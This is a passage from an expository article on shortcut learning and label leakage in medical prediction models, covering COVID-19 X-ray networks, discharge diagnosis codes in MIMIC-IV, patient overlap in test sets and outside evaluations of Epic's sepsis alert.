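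To find the cues the network used, the researchers first made saliency maps, which color each pixel by its influence on the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows that journals had added, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect the output, but not which features the network detects there.

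The researchers then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative films to look positive, and vice versa. This network added or removed cloudiness in the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. The diagnostic networks usually assigned the redrawn films to the other group, so they relied largely on features that the redrawing had changed.

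Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited films by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive films, raised the odds about 700-fold. These edits show that the model responded to irrelevant details, but they involved too few films to show how much of its overall performance depended on those details.

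Even the performance that carried over to the second dataset may not have come from signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognize a patient's sex in both datasets, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. Hospitals often take X-rays from the front when patients are too ill to stand in the usual position. If infected patients are more often male or more often X-rayed from the front in both datasets, a network can use these cues to score well on an external test too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed.

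### A matched study of coughs

A better comparison group can reveal shortcuts that external tests miss. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used such a group in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers*. Earlier studies had reported that AI could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. As part of the UK government's pandemic response, the team collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive.

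The AUROC was 0.846 in the full data. It fell to 0.619 after the researchers matched infected people with uninfected people who had similar recorded characteristics, including symptoms.

An invented example shows why matching matters. Suppose that 80% of the infected volunteers feel ill but only 20% of the uninfected ones do. An audio model that detects only whether someone feels ill will have an AUROC of 0.80. If each infected person is paired with an uninfected person who feels just as ill, its AUROC falls to 0.5.

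Symptoms are a real effect of the virus, but a health service can ask people about them without recording any audio. Matching people by symptoms tests whether the sound adds information. Coppock and colleagues also found that predictions from reported symptoms were better than those from audio. The 0.619 that remained after matching might reflect a faint sound of the infection or an unrecorded difference between the groups.

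### Beer, age and race

A network can predict things from an image that the image could not plausibly show. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, with an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The networks were using other information in the X-rays that correlated with diet, such as traces of the clinic and the patient's characteristics. Adjusting the images beforehand did not remove this information.

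People reject this result because the question is absurd. If the same networks had predicted a joint disease with an AUROC of 0.73, a journal might well have published the result as a discovery. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that an image contains a sign of a disease, particularly if doctors have never seen such a sign there.

A patient's age is harder to judge as a cue than a metal marker or a chest drain. A metal marker is not a sign of pneumonia, and a chest drain, though a sign of a collapsed lung, is missing when a doctor still needs the diagnosis. But many diseases are more common in older people, and a radiologist would want to know the patient's age. A network that estimates age from the bones and adjusts the risk may be doing something sensible, or it may be copying an accident of the training data, for example if most of the older patients came from a ward with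 sicker people.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained networks to predict both a disease and the patient's age from the same internal features. They varied how strongly the age task influenced those features, so that some networks held more information about age than others. They then checked whether the networks with more of this information treated age groups less equally. If they did, age was probably acting as a shortcut. In some tests the inequality stayed the same, so it must have had another cause.

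The test can be used even when age is relevant to the disease, which makes it useful for cases like this one. But it measures unequal performance, so it could miss a shortcut that harms every group equally. It also requires a record of the characteristic being tested.

Race could also serve as a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues found in 2022 that networks could identify patients' recorded race from chest X-rays, even though doctors could not. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) points out that this does not show that diagnostic networks use race. It cites Glocker and colleagues, who found that networks trained to diagnose a single disease held about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary photographs, so any racial shortcut in them was small. Other researchers had found that standard models missed disease more often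 in Black patients, but such gaps tended to disappear after Glocker and colleagues accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

A model can perform differently for two groups because of a cue unrelated to the group itself. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined X-ray collections in which men and women with collapsed lungs had drains at different rates, and networks performed differently for the two sexes. When the researchers balanced the number of drains, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant, so removing information about sex from the network would have been the wrong remedy.

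### Auditing a dataset

The simplest audit compares a model's performance across groups, such as men and women or patients with and without chest drains. This works only for features that someone has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this comparison misses failures caused by differences in the image signal that are not in the clinical record.

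Sorting films by the network's internal features can help find unrecorded groups. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with the collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84% of the films in a group with few errors, but in only 17% in a group with many. A radiologist comparing the two groups could have spotted the difference. On a collection of bone X-rays, however, the same method failed to separate groups the researchers already knew about.

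Researchers can also audit a model by hiding the part of the image that should matter for the diagnosis. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out the lungs in X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. A network trained on complete X-rays could still detect fluid around the lungs with an AUROC of 0.86. Given only the lungs, it scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In contrast, networks trained and tested on eye photographs without the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, scored 0.58 or less at detecting the disease. Language models can also answer questions about an X-ray they have not been given.

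The X-ray result suggests, but does not prove, that the network used a shortcut. Fluid can lie just outside the outline of the lungs, and the shape of a blacked-out area may reveal disease. The team therefore also covered the lungs with plain rectangles and trained new networks on the rest of the image. These networks still scored at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia. On uncovered X-rays from NIH, however, they scored only 0.58 and 0.52, as one would expect if they had learned patterns specific to where their training X-rays were taken.

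Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, went further and shuffled the pixels of each image at random. Shuffling destroys the anatomy but leaves the overall mix of light and dark, which often depends on the scanner. If a network trained on shuffled images can still predict the disease, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. The team then used this to estimate how the ordinary model would do elsewhere:

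estimated external AUROC = ordinary AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

One COVID-19 model had an ordinary AUROC of 0.99 and a shuffled AUROC of 0.80. The formula gives an estimated external AUROC of 0.69, and the model scored 0.64 on X-rays from another hospital. On average across the study's 13 datasets, which also included heart tracings and doctors' notes, ordinary testing overestimated external AUROC by about 0.20, while the corrected estimate was about 0.04 too low.

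Some of the formula's errors are much larger than the average. For one set of heart tracings, it predicted 0.52 and the real result was 0.70. For networks trained on the Stanford X-rays, the uncorrected figure was closer to the real result than the formula's prediction was. The formula assumes that the mix of light and dark pixels contains no medical information, but pneumonia makes lungs look whiter on an X-ray. It also assumes that shortcuts are still detectable after the pixels are shuffled. Shuffling makes a chest drain unrecognizable, so this audit could pass a dataset in which most X-rays of collapsed lungs showed drains.

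Some problems turn up only when people look at the images. In PadChest, Pedersen and colleagues found duplicate images, patients with conflicting records of their sex, and a skull X-ray labeled with lung diseases.

### Balancing and correcting the data

Once developers know about a cue, they can balance the training data so that it no longer predicts the disease. Zech and colleagues did this in their experiment by making pneumonia equally common at each hospital. When some combinations of disease and cue are rare, such as collapsed lungs without drains, developers commonly show the network those cases more often. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared this method with ones that make a network store information about the disease separately from information about the cue. Combining the two approaches gave the best results.

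Balancing can work only if developers know the cue, have it recorded for each patient, and have examples of the rare combinations. The first COVID-19 dataset had no positive films from NIH, so the network could not be shown more of them. DeGrave and colleagues point out that training the network to ignore the source would not have worked either, because the source and the diagnosis matched perfectly.

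An alternative is to remove traces of the source from the images. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) suggests how hard this is, though for a different technology: scanners that send laser light into the body and build a picture from the sound the tissue gives off. Even scanners of the same model left different traces. The team filled in data from broken sensors, reduced the noise and aligned the images, which removed most of the visible differences. A network could still identify the scanner with an AUROC of 1.0, or 0.98 from a patch of tissue 3 millimeters wide.

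Researchers also trained networks to detect narrowed arteries in the legs. If one scanner had supplied more of the images of sick patients, the network used the scanner as a cue, and its performance dropped when the link between scanner and disease changed. Balancing the training data to remove that link kept performance stable, even though the images still contained traces of the scanner.

Developers can also show the network where the disease is. Rueckel and colleagues trained their final model on 75,067 films on which people had outlined every collapsed lung. Its AUROC was 0.892 for patients with tubes and 0.831 for those without, compared with 0.767 and 0.601 for an earlier prototype that had outlines for only about half of its positive cases. The tubes still made a difference, mainly for small collapses. The final model was also trained on films from a wider range of hospitals, including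 a few from the one that supplied the test, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement. The main advantage of outlines is that they can reduce the model's reliance on cues that nobody has identified, but drawing them takes a lot of expert time.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, propose correcting a model's scores after training. They trained a standard network on a set in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had drains and most films without a collapse had none. When they tested it on patients where every sick patient had a drain and no healthy patient did, the AUROC was 0.995. When they reversed this, the AUROC fell to 0.226, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the network usually ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them.

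Their correction treats the drain as a difference in how common the disease is. Suppose that 75% of the training films with drains show a collapse, compared with 25% of those without. In simplified form, the correction divides the odds that the network gives by the odds for that group:

corrected odds = network's odds ÷ odds of disease in the film's group

A film with a drain and a score of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1. The odds for its group are also 3 to 1, and dividing the film's odds by the group's gives corrected odds of 1 to 1, a score of 0.5. A film without a drain and with a score of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, and the odds for its group are 1 to 3. Its corrected odds are 3 to 1, a score of 0.75, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher.

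After this kind of correction, the standard network scored 0.73 in both tests, so it had evidently learned something about collapsed lungs as well as drains. Large pretrained image models had a less severe form of the same weakness. Two of them scored about 0.9 when the drains matched the disease, but 0.57 and 0.64 when the researchers reversed the pattern.

The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and it does not correct for cues that nobody has noticed. The Stanford test set contained only 100 films, and its drain labels came from a program. The correction also lowered the standard network's score from 0.995 to 0.73 on films where the presence of a drain matched the presence of disease. This drop matters less than it seems because much of the higher score came from recognizing patients whom doctors had already treated.

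## Predicting hospital deaths from discharge codes

A chest drain can mislead an X-ray network because doctors insert it after making the diagnosis. Hospital records contain many other traces of later events, including diagnosis codes, which coders assign after discharge. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well a model could predict death in hospital from those codes alone.

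The data came from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, and covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. Each admission can have up to 39 diagnosis codes, according to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. Ramadan and colleagues deliberately left out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, and trained three standard models on the codes alone. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, boosted trees 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. These scores were higher than those of published models that used much more information about each patient from the same database.

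### Codes that reveal the outcome

Logistic regression gives every code an odds ratio, the factor by which the code multiplies the odds of death if the patient's other codes stay the same. These were the four largest:

| Code | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding under the skull with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
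| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |

If a patient's other codes imply a 2% risk of death, adding the code for palliative care raises the risk to 67%.

The code for brain death records the outcome itself, because a patient whose whole brain has permanently stopped working is legally dead in the United States. Cardiac arrest often comes shortly before death. Palliative care aims at comfort rather than cure, and hospital doctors often turn to it when they expect a patient to die, so its code reflects that expectation. The random forest and the boosted trees also relied heavily on the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders.

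Correct timing would not make such codes much more useful. In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the example of predicting death when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The information is available by then, but the doctors already know what will happen. Albu and colleagues suggest counting contact with palliative care as part of the outcome, so that the model has to predict it instead of using it as a cue.

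For the boosted trees, the 17th most important code was a superficial injury to the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors pay attention to such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code may signal survival. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and the ranking measures only how much a code improves the predictions, not whether it raises or lowers the risk. Some of the large odds ratios in the logistic regression are also strange, such as 96 for a temporary loss of vision and 37 for a sinus infection.

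### What was available on each day

Ramadan and colleagues describe an imaginary patient who arrives with abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection) and dies after a cardiac arrest. With invented dates, the case might look like this:

| When | What happens | Information available to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | The patient arrives with abdominal pain | Age, complaint, vital signs, diagnoses from earlier admissions |
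| Day 1, evening | A scan shows appendicitis and surgeons operate | Blood results, scan report, diagnosis in the doctors' notes |
| Day 3 | Septic shock | Falling blood pressure, new drugs, transfer to intensive care |
| Day 5 | Cardiac arrest and death | The arrest, too late for a useful prediction |
| Days or weeks later | Coders read the signed notes | Codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest |

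A model trained on the final codes gets all three diagnoses at once and can easily predict the death, but none of those codes exists on the first morning. The abdominal pain, known from the start, will probably be missing from the final list, because under the CDC guidelines coders normally leave out symptoms that routinely accompany a diagnosed disease. The final codes therefore include information that wasn't yet available on the first morning and omit some that was.

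### How often researchers use these codes

To see how common the problem is, Ramadan and colleagues searched for studies that had built prediction models from MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, and reviewed the 100 with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs. Ramadan and colleagues note that the documentation of both databases warns against this. A more recent study, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, also predicts hospital deaths from the diagnosis and procedure codes of each admission.

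The review does not show how much the codes distorted each study's results. A model that used only codes for long-standing diseases such as diabetes may have gained little from hindsight. The review covered only the MIMIC databases. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which outsiders usually cannot check, but they acknowledge having no evidence for this.

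It is also unclear how much of the 0.976 came from leakage. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, excluded diagnosis codes because MIMIC-IV gives no times for them. Their model used age, sex, and the vital signs and laboratory results from the first 48 hours in intensive care, and its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.90. The two results are not directly comparable, because all of their patients had spent at least two days in intensive care and 13% died. Patients who are all seriously ill are harder to rank. Uddin and colleagues had made a similar mistake in an earlier version of their model, whose inputs included the total length of the stay in intensive care, which nobody knows until the stay is over.

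### Diagnoses that doctors know at admission

Doctors know some diagnoses from the start, which is one argument for using diagnosis codes. A broken leg or a burn is obvious on arrival, and a patient's diabetes may have been on record for years. Ramadan and colleagues accept that some diagnoses are known early, but MIMIC's final list of codes does not show which ones.

According to Ramadan and colleagues, the flag that coders add to conditions present on admission does not solve the problem. Coders assign it after they have chosen the final codes, so it does not show when the doctors found out about a condition. MIMIC's diagnosis table has no column for the flag, but other datasets may include it.

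For the patient with abdominal pain, keeping only the flagged codes would remove septic shock and cardiac arrest, which began later, but keep appendicitis, which nobody had diagnosed on the first morning. The flag can therefore remove some of the worst leaks, but not all. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, although Ramadan and colleagues warn that hospitals may still revise them while settling bills with insurers.

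### The same patient in the training and test sets

Even with properly timed inputs, a test can be misleading if it includes patients from the training set. Ramadan and colleagues avoided this by removing such patients from their test set. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, examined this problem in their own models. They had trained the models to predict eight diagnoses from 29,083 MIMIC chest X-rays of 10,479 patients, along with patient-record data such as age, heart rate and blood counts. Because they had split the X-rays at random, 77% of the test X-rays came from patients who also had X-rays in the development data.

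The dataset came from an earlier project that had assigned the same record data and labels to all of a patient's films. A model could therefore identify a patient from the exact combination of values and repeat the label. To show this, Bui and colleagues built a lookup table that copies the label of a training film with identical values. They compared it with trained models using the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, with more weight on sensitivity.

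| How they split the data | AUROC, model using record data | F2, same model | F2, lookup table | F2, calling every film positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By film | 0.960 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.282 |
| By patient | 0.592 | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.282 |

When all of a patient's films were on the same side of the split, the model did no better on F2 than calling every film positive. The worst case was scoliosis, a curved spine, with 150 films from only 45 patients. Its F2 score was 0.86 when the data were split by film, and zero when each patient counted once and appeared on only one side.

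### Labels from a different admission

Many of the copied labels were also wrong. Bui and colleagues traced them back to the diagnosis codes and found that each patient's labels came from a single admission. The labels came from the film's own admission for 36% of the films, from an earlier one for 32%, and from a later one for 32%. A film of healthy lungs could be labeled as pneumonia because the patient developed it three years later. A third of the films labeled as pneumonia came from admissions with no pneumonia code.

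The earlier project had also chosen codes by searching their titles for keywords, so "age-related osteoporosis without current pathological fracture" counted as a fracture. Only 11% of the patients labeled with tuberculosis had a code for the disease itself. The others had codes for findings such as a past infection or a skin-test reaction.

The wrong labels made duplicate patients a bigger problem. When Bui and colleagues gave each film the labels of its own admission but still split the data by film, the F2 score fell from 0.791 to 0.421. With labels taken from each film's radiology report, the score was 0.394 when they split by film and 0.373 when they split by patient. The difference was small, probably because copying the label of a patient's other film gave the right answer less often. Duplicate patients therefore matter most when the label stays the same from one film to the next,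 as it does for a chronic disease.

After Bui and colleagues corrected both errors, the original record data gave an AUROC of only 0.58. Age and the diagnoses from earlier admissions, which doctors could have known at the time of the X-ray, gave 0.74. This supports using older codes, but they helped mainly with chronic conditions such as arthritis. For pneumonia, predicting it for everyone who had had it before was much worse than calling every X-ray positive.

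### Rebuilding the record from storage times

Ramadan and colleagues recommend preventing leakage by choosing the moment of prediction in advance and using only data the hospital's computer system had stored by then. Developers can arrange each patient's entries on a timeline by when they were stored, and ask doctors and data specialists whether anything appears too early. The same check works for a language model that reads the full chart.

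Other timestamps can also give a model information too early. Suppose a nurse draws blood for a culture at 10 a.m. on Tuesday and the laboratory reports bacteria on Wednesday afternoon. If a researcher files the result under the time of the blood draw, a model making a prediction at noon on Tuesday receives it a day early. Albu and colleagues therefore recommend using the result time for inputs. They recommend the time of the blood draw for the label, because the bacteria were in the patient's blood then. If an entry has no time, the cautious choice is to treat it as arriving at the end of the period it covers, which for diagnosis codes is the end of the admission.

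This method can fail if the system has overwritten older entries. Albu and colleagues note that most systems don't keep a full history of changes, and that a timestamp may show only the latest edit. If a laboratory corrects a value at 5 p.m., the stored data may no longer include the value doctors saw at noon.

Storage times also don't show whether researchers used the outcome to choose which part of each stay to include. Lasko and colleagues describe a common design in which data for patients with sepsis end when the sepsis begins, while data for other patients continue until discharge. A model can then identify the patients without sepsis from events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, even though every entry has the correct time.

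Doctors' notes can also reveal what is about to happen. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, predicted whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. Notes written on the day of the operation may already mention plans to send the patient home, so the researchers masked words such as "discharge" and phrases such as "by morning". It is hard to tell how well the masking worked, because the published figures imply that about 23% of patients went home the next day in the test without masking but only 4% in the test with it. The study also has a version of the problem that Lasko and colleagues describe. Patients who went home the next day had notes only from the day of surgery, while those who stayed longer could also have later notes, showing that they were still in hospital.

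*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) also warns that filtering by time misses indirect signals in notes. Whether these signals are a problem depends on what the model is for. A model that finds discharge plans in the notes may help a manager estimate how many beds will be free tomorrow, but a doctor deciding whether a patient is well enough to leave learns nothing from a model that repeats the doctor's own plan. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) likewise argues that the usual "no time machine" rule is not enough and that developers must consider how people will use the predictions. An order for a blood culture can have an accurate timestamp and still show that a doctor already suspects an infection.

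## The Epic sepsis alert and doctors' suspicions

Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. Many hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when someone seems to be developing sepsis. An alert is most useful if it arrives before doctors suspect sepsis.

The most widely studied of these programs comes from Epic Systems. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 56% of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's record software. Epic trained the first version of the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that recalculates a score between 0 and 100 every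 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggests that hospitals send an alert once the score reaches a threshold between 5 and 8. One of the inputs is antibiotics, an odd choice for an early warning because a doctor who prescribes them usually suspects an infection already.

### The developer's figures and an outside test

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for this model, according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

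According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. The threshold affects the number of alerts but cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold.

A better explanation is that Epic and the Michigan team used different labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which show only imprecisely when sepsis began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another outside evaluation that also used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83,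 at the top of Epic's range.

### Scores from before the doctors' first order

Neither figure shows whether the model gave doctors new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this on the Michigan records in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The records do not show when a doctor first suspected sepsis, so they used recognition proxies, which are recorded acts that imply suspicion: orders for a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids.

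The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Hospitals have a reason to act early because an official US quality measure rewards prompt treatment.

Kamran and colleagues gave each hospitalization a single score, the highest one the model had produced up to a certain cut-off point, and then moved the cut-off. With invented numbers, one patient's morning might look like this:

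| Time | What happens | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Fever and fast pulse | 3 |
| 9:00 | Doctor orders a blood culture and a lactate test | 4 |
| 9:40 | Doctor orders antibiotics | 9 |
| 10:30 | Patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 12 |
| 14:00 | Transfer to intensive care | 40 |

This patient's highest score over the whole stay is 40. The highest score before the patient meets the sepsis criteria is 9, which is still enough for an alert at a threshold of 6, but the highest before the doctor's first order is 3. The alert would have come 50 minutes before the formal onset of sepsis, but 40 minutes after the doctor ordered the blood culture.

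These were the results for all patients, with sensitivity and positive predictive value at a threshold of 6:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row matters little in practice because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The second row is the usual test of an early warning, and its result is consistent with the 0.63 from 2021. In the third row, the model does no better than guessing. About 5% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, so a positive predictive value of 5% means that patients with an alert were no more likely to have sepsis than the average patient.

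The AUROC was 0.53 for scores from before the blood culture order and 0.61 for scores from before the fluid order. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so scores from before that order lack the model's best clue. Timing could also explain part of the difference. Doctors typically ordered fluids at about the time patients met the criteria, so using the fluid order as the cut-off removed few scores.

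If the model mostly reflects what doctors already suspect, its alerts should not speed up treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite an evaluation that found that patients at a hospital using the model did not get antibiotics any sooner. But Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the introduction of an alert based on the model. They warn that this study identified sepsis from billing codes and that staff may simply have started to record milder cases.

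### Less data or fewer clues?

A less damning explanation for the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is that any model has less data early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first recognition proxy and 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders on record. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before the first sign of treatment than on those made before the sepsis criteria were met, although the gap was smaller for patients with more orders.

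They also built a comparison model that used no orders, only vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and information from past visits. Its AUROC was 0.60 before the criteria were met and 0.51 before treatment, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The larger drop suggests that Epic's model relied on the doctors' orders. But the comparison model's AUROC fell even though it used no orders, so more than half of the drop in Epic's model may have other causes. Kamran and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the orders and partly to other causes.

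### The highest of many scores

An AUROC below 0.5 is strange because it means that patients without sepsis tended to score slightly higher than patients with it. The way the researchers summarized each stay may partly explain this, because a patient scored 200 times has more chances of an unusually high score than one scored 10 times.

Suppose that the scores are random numbers with no information about anyone's health. One patient has sepsis and m scores, and another has no sepsis and n scores. The highest of all m + n numbers is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it belongs to the patient with sepsis is

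m / (m + n)

At Michigan, the median patient with sepsis met the criteria after 5 hours and left the hospital after 268. The median patient without sepsis left after 86 hours. With one score every 20 minutes, and treating every patient as if these medians applied, random numbers would give these results:

| Scores included | With sepsis | Without sepsis | AUROC of random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
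| Until discharge | 804 | 258 | 0.76 |
| Before the criteria were met | 15 | 258 | 0.05 |

Real scores would distort the result in the same direction but much less, because each score is similar to the one before it, so 258 of them contain far fewer than 258 independent chances. Long stays probably inflated the 0.87, and short observation periods probably lowered the 0.62. Cutting off the sepsis patients' scores even earlier would lower the AUROC further, unless the patients without sepsis lost a similar share of their scores. The check with five groups does not settle whether the length of observation distorted the results, because it compared each group with all patients without sepsis.

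The unequal periods could therefore have pushed a nearly useless model from just above 0.5 to just below it, or hidden a modest ability to predict sepsis. They also affected the comparison model, which may be why it reached only 0.51. The fairest reading is that the study found no evidence that Epic's model could identify sepsis before doctors did, though it does not show that the model ranked patients backwards. The unequal periods are a weaker reason to discount the low positive predictive value, because ward staff would have to respond to the false alarms from long stays.

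The same method can also make a model look better. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital encounters in the Boston area. It used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole visit for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. But many patients without sepsis had only short emergency visits (median 4.7 hours), which left little time for a high score to occur.

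Tuttle and colleagues then repeated the test for each hour after admission, taking each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with 6 when they counted each patient once. When they also silenced a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. They did not adapt the model to local data, and hospitals that do may get better results.

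### The second version

Epic released this second version in 2022. It replaces the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions prospectively on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. They used the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as a proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis.

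| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Sepsis patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

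The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded scores generated after the first order. The second version also outperformed the first at every site. Before the criteria were met, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were consistent with the outside results.

The alerts were still mostly wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not develop sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. In a separate test at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, Dutta and colleagues found that the second version's positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds so high that few patients reached them.

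The last row of the table shows a further limit on the result. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because these early scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed almost a third of the sepsis cases, which the model could not have reliably warned about.

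The mix of patients may also have affected the AUROCs. They were highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the model scored each patient only 11 or 16 times, as one would expect if short visits raise the AUROC. But these two systems also had more cases that began in the emergency department, which are probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward, so the number of scores may not be the cause.

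Dutta and colleagues' data show how much easy comparisons can raise a model's score. Of their 198,494 encounters, 68% were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department and 0.80 among those admitted directly. A doctor on a ward needs help with patients ill enough to stay, but including people with minor complaints raises a sepsis model's score, much as pooling two hospitals raised the score of the pneumonia network.

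### When does sepsis begin?

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers combine several entries in the record. Dutta and colleagues compared three common definitions on the same patients, with the same scores from the second version. The differences are large:

| Definition | Main use | What starts the clock | Cases | Median time from arrival | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
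| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
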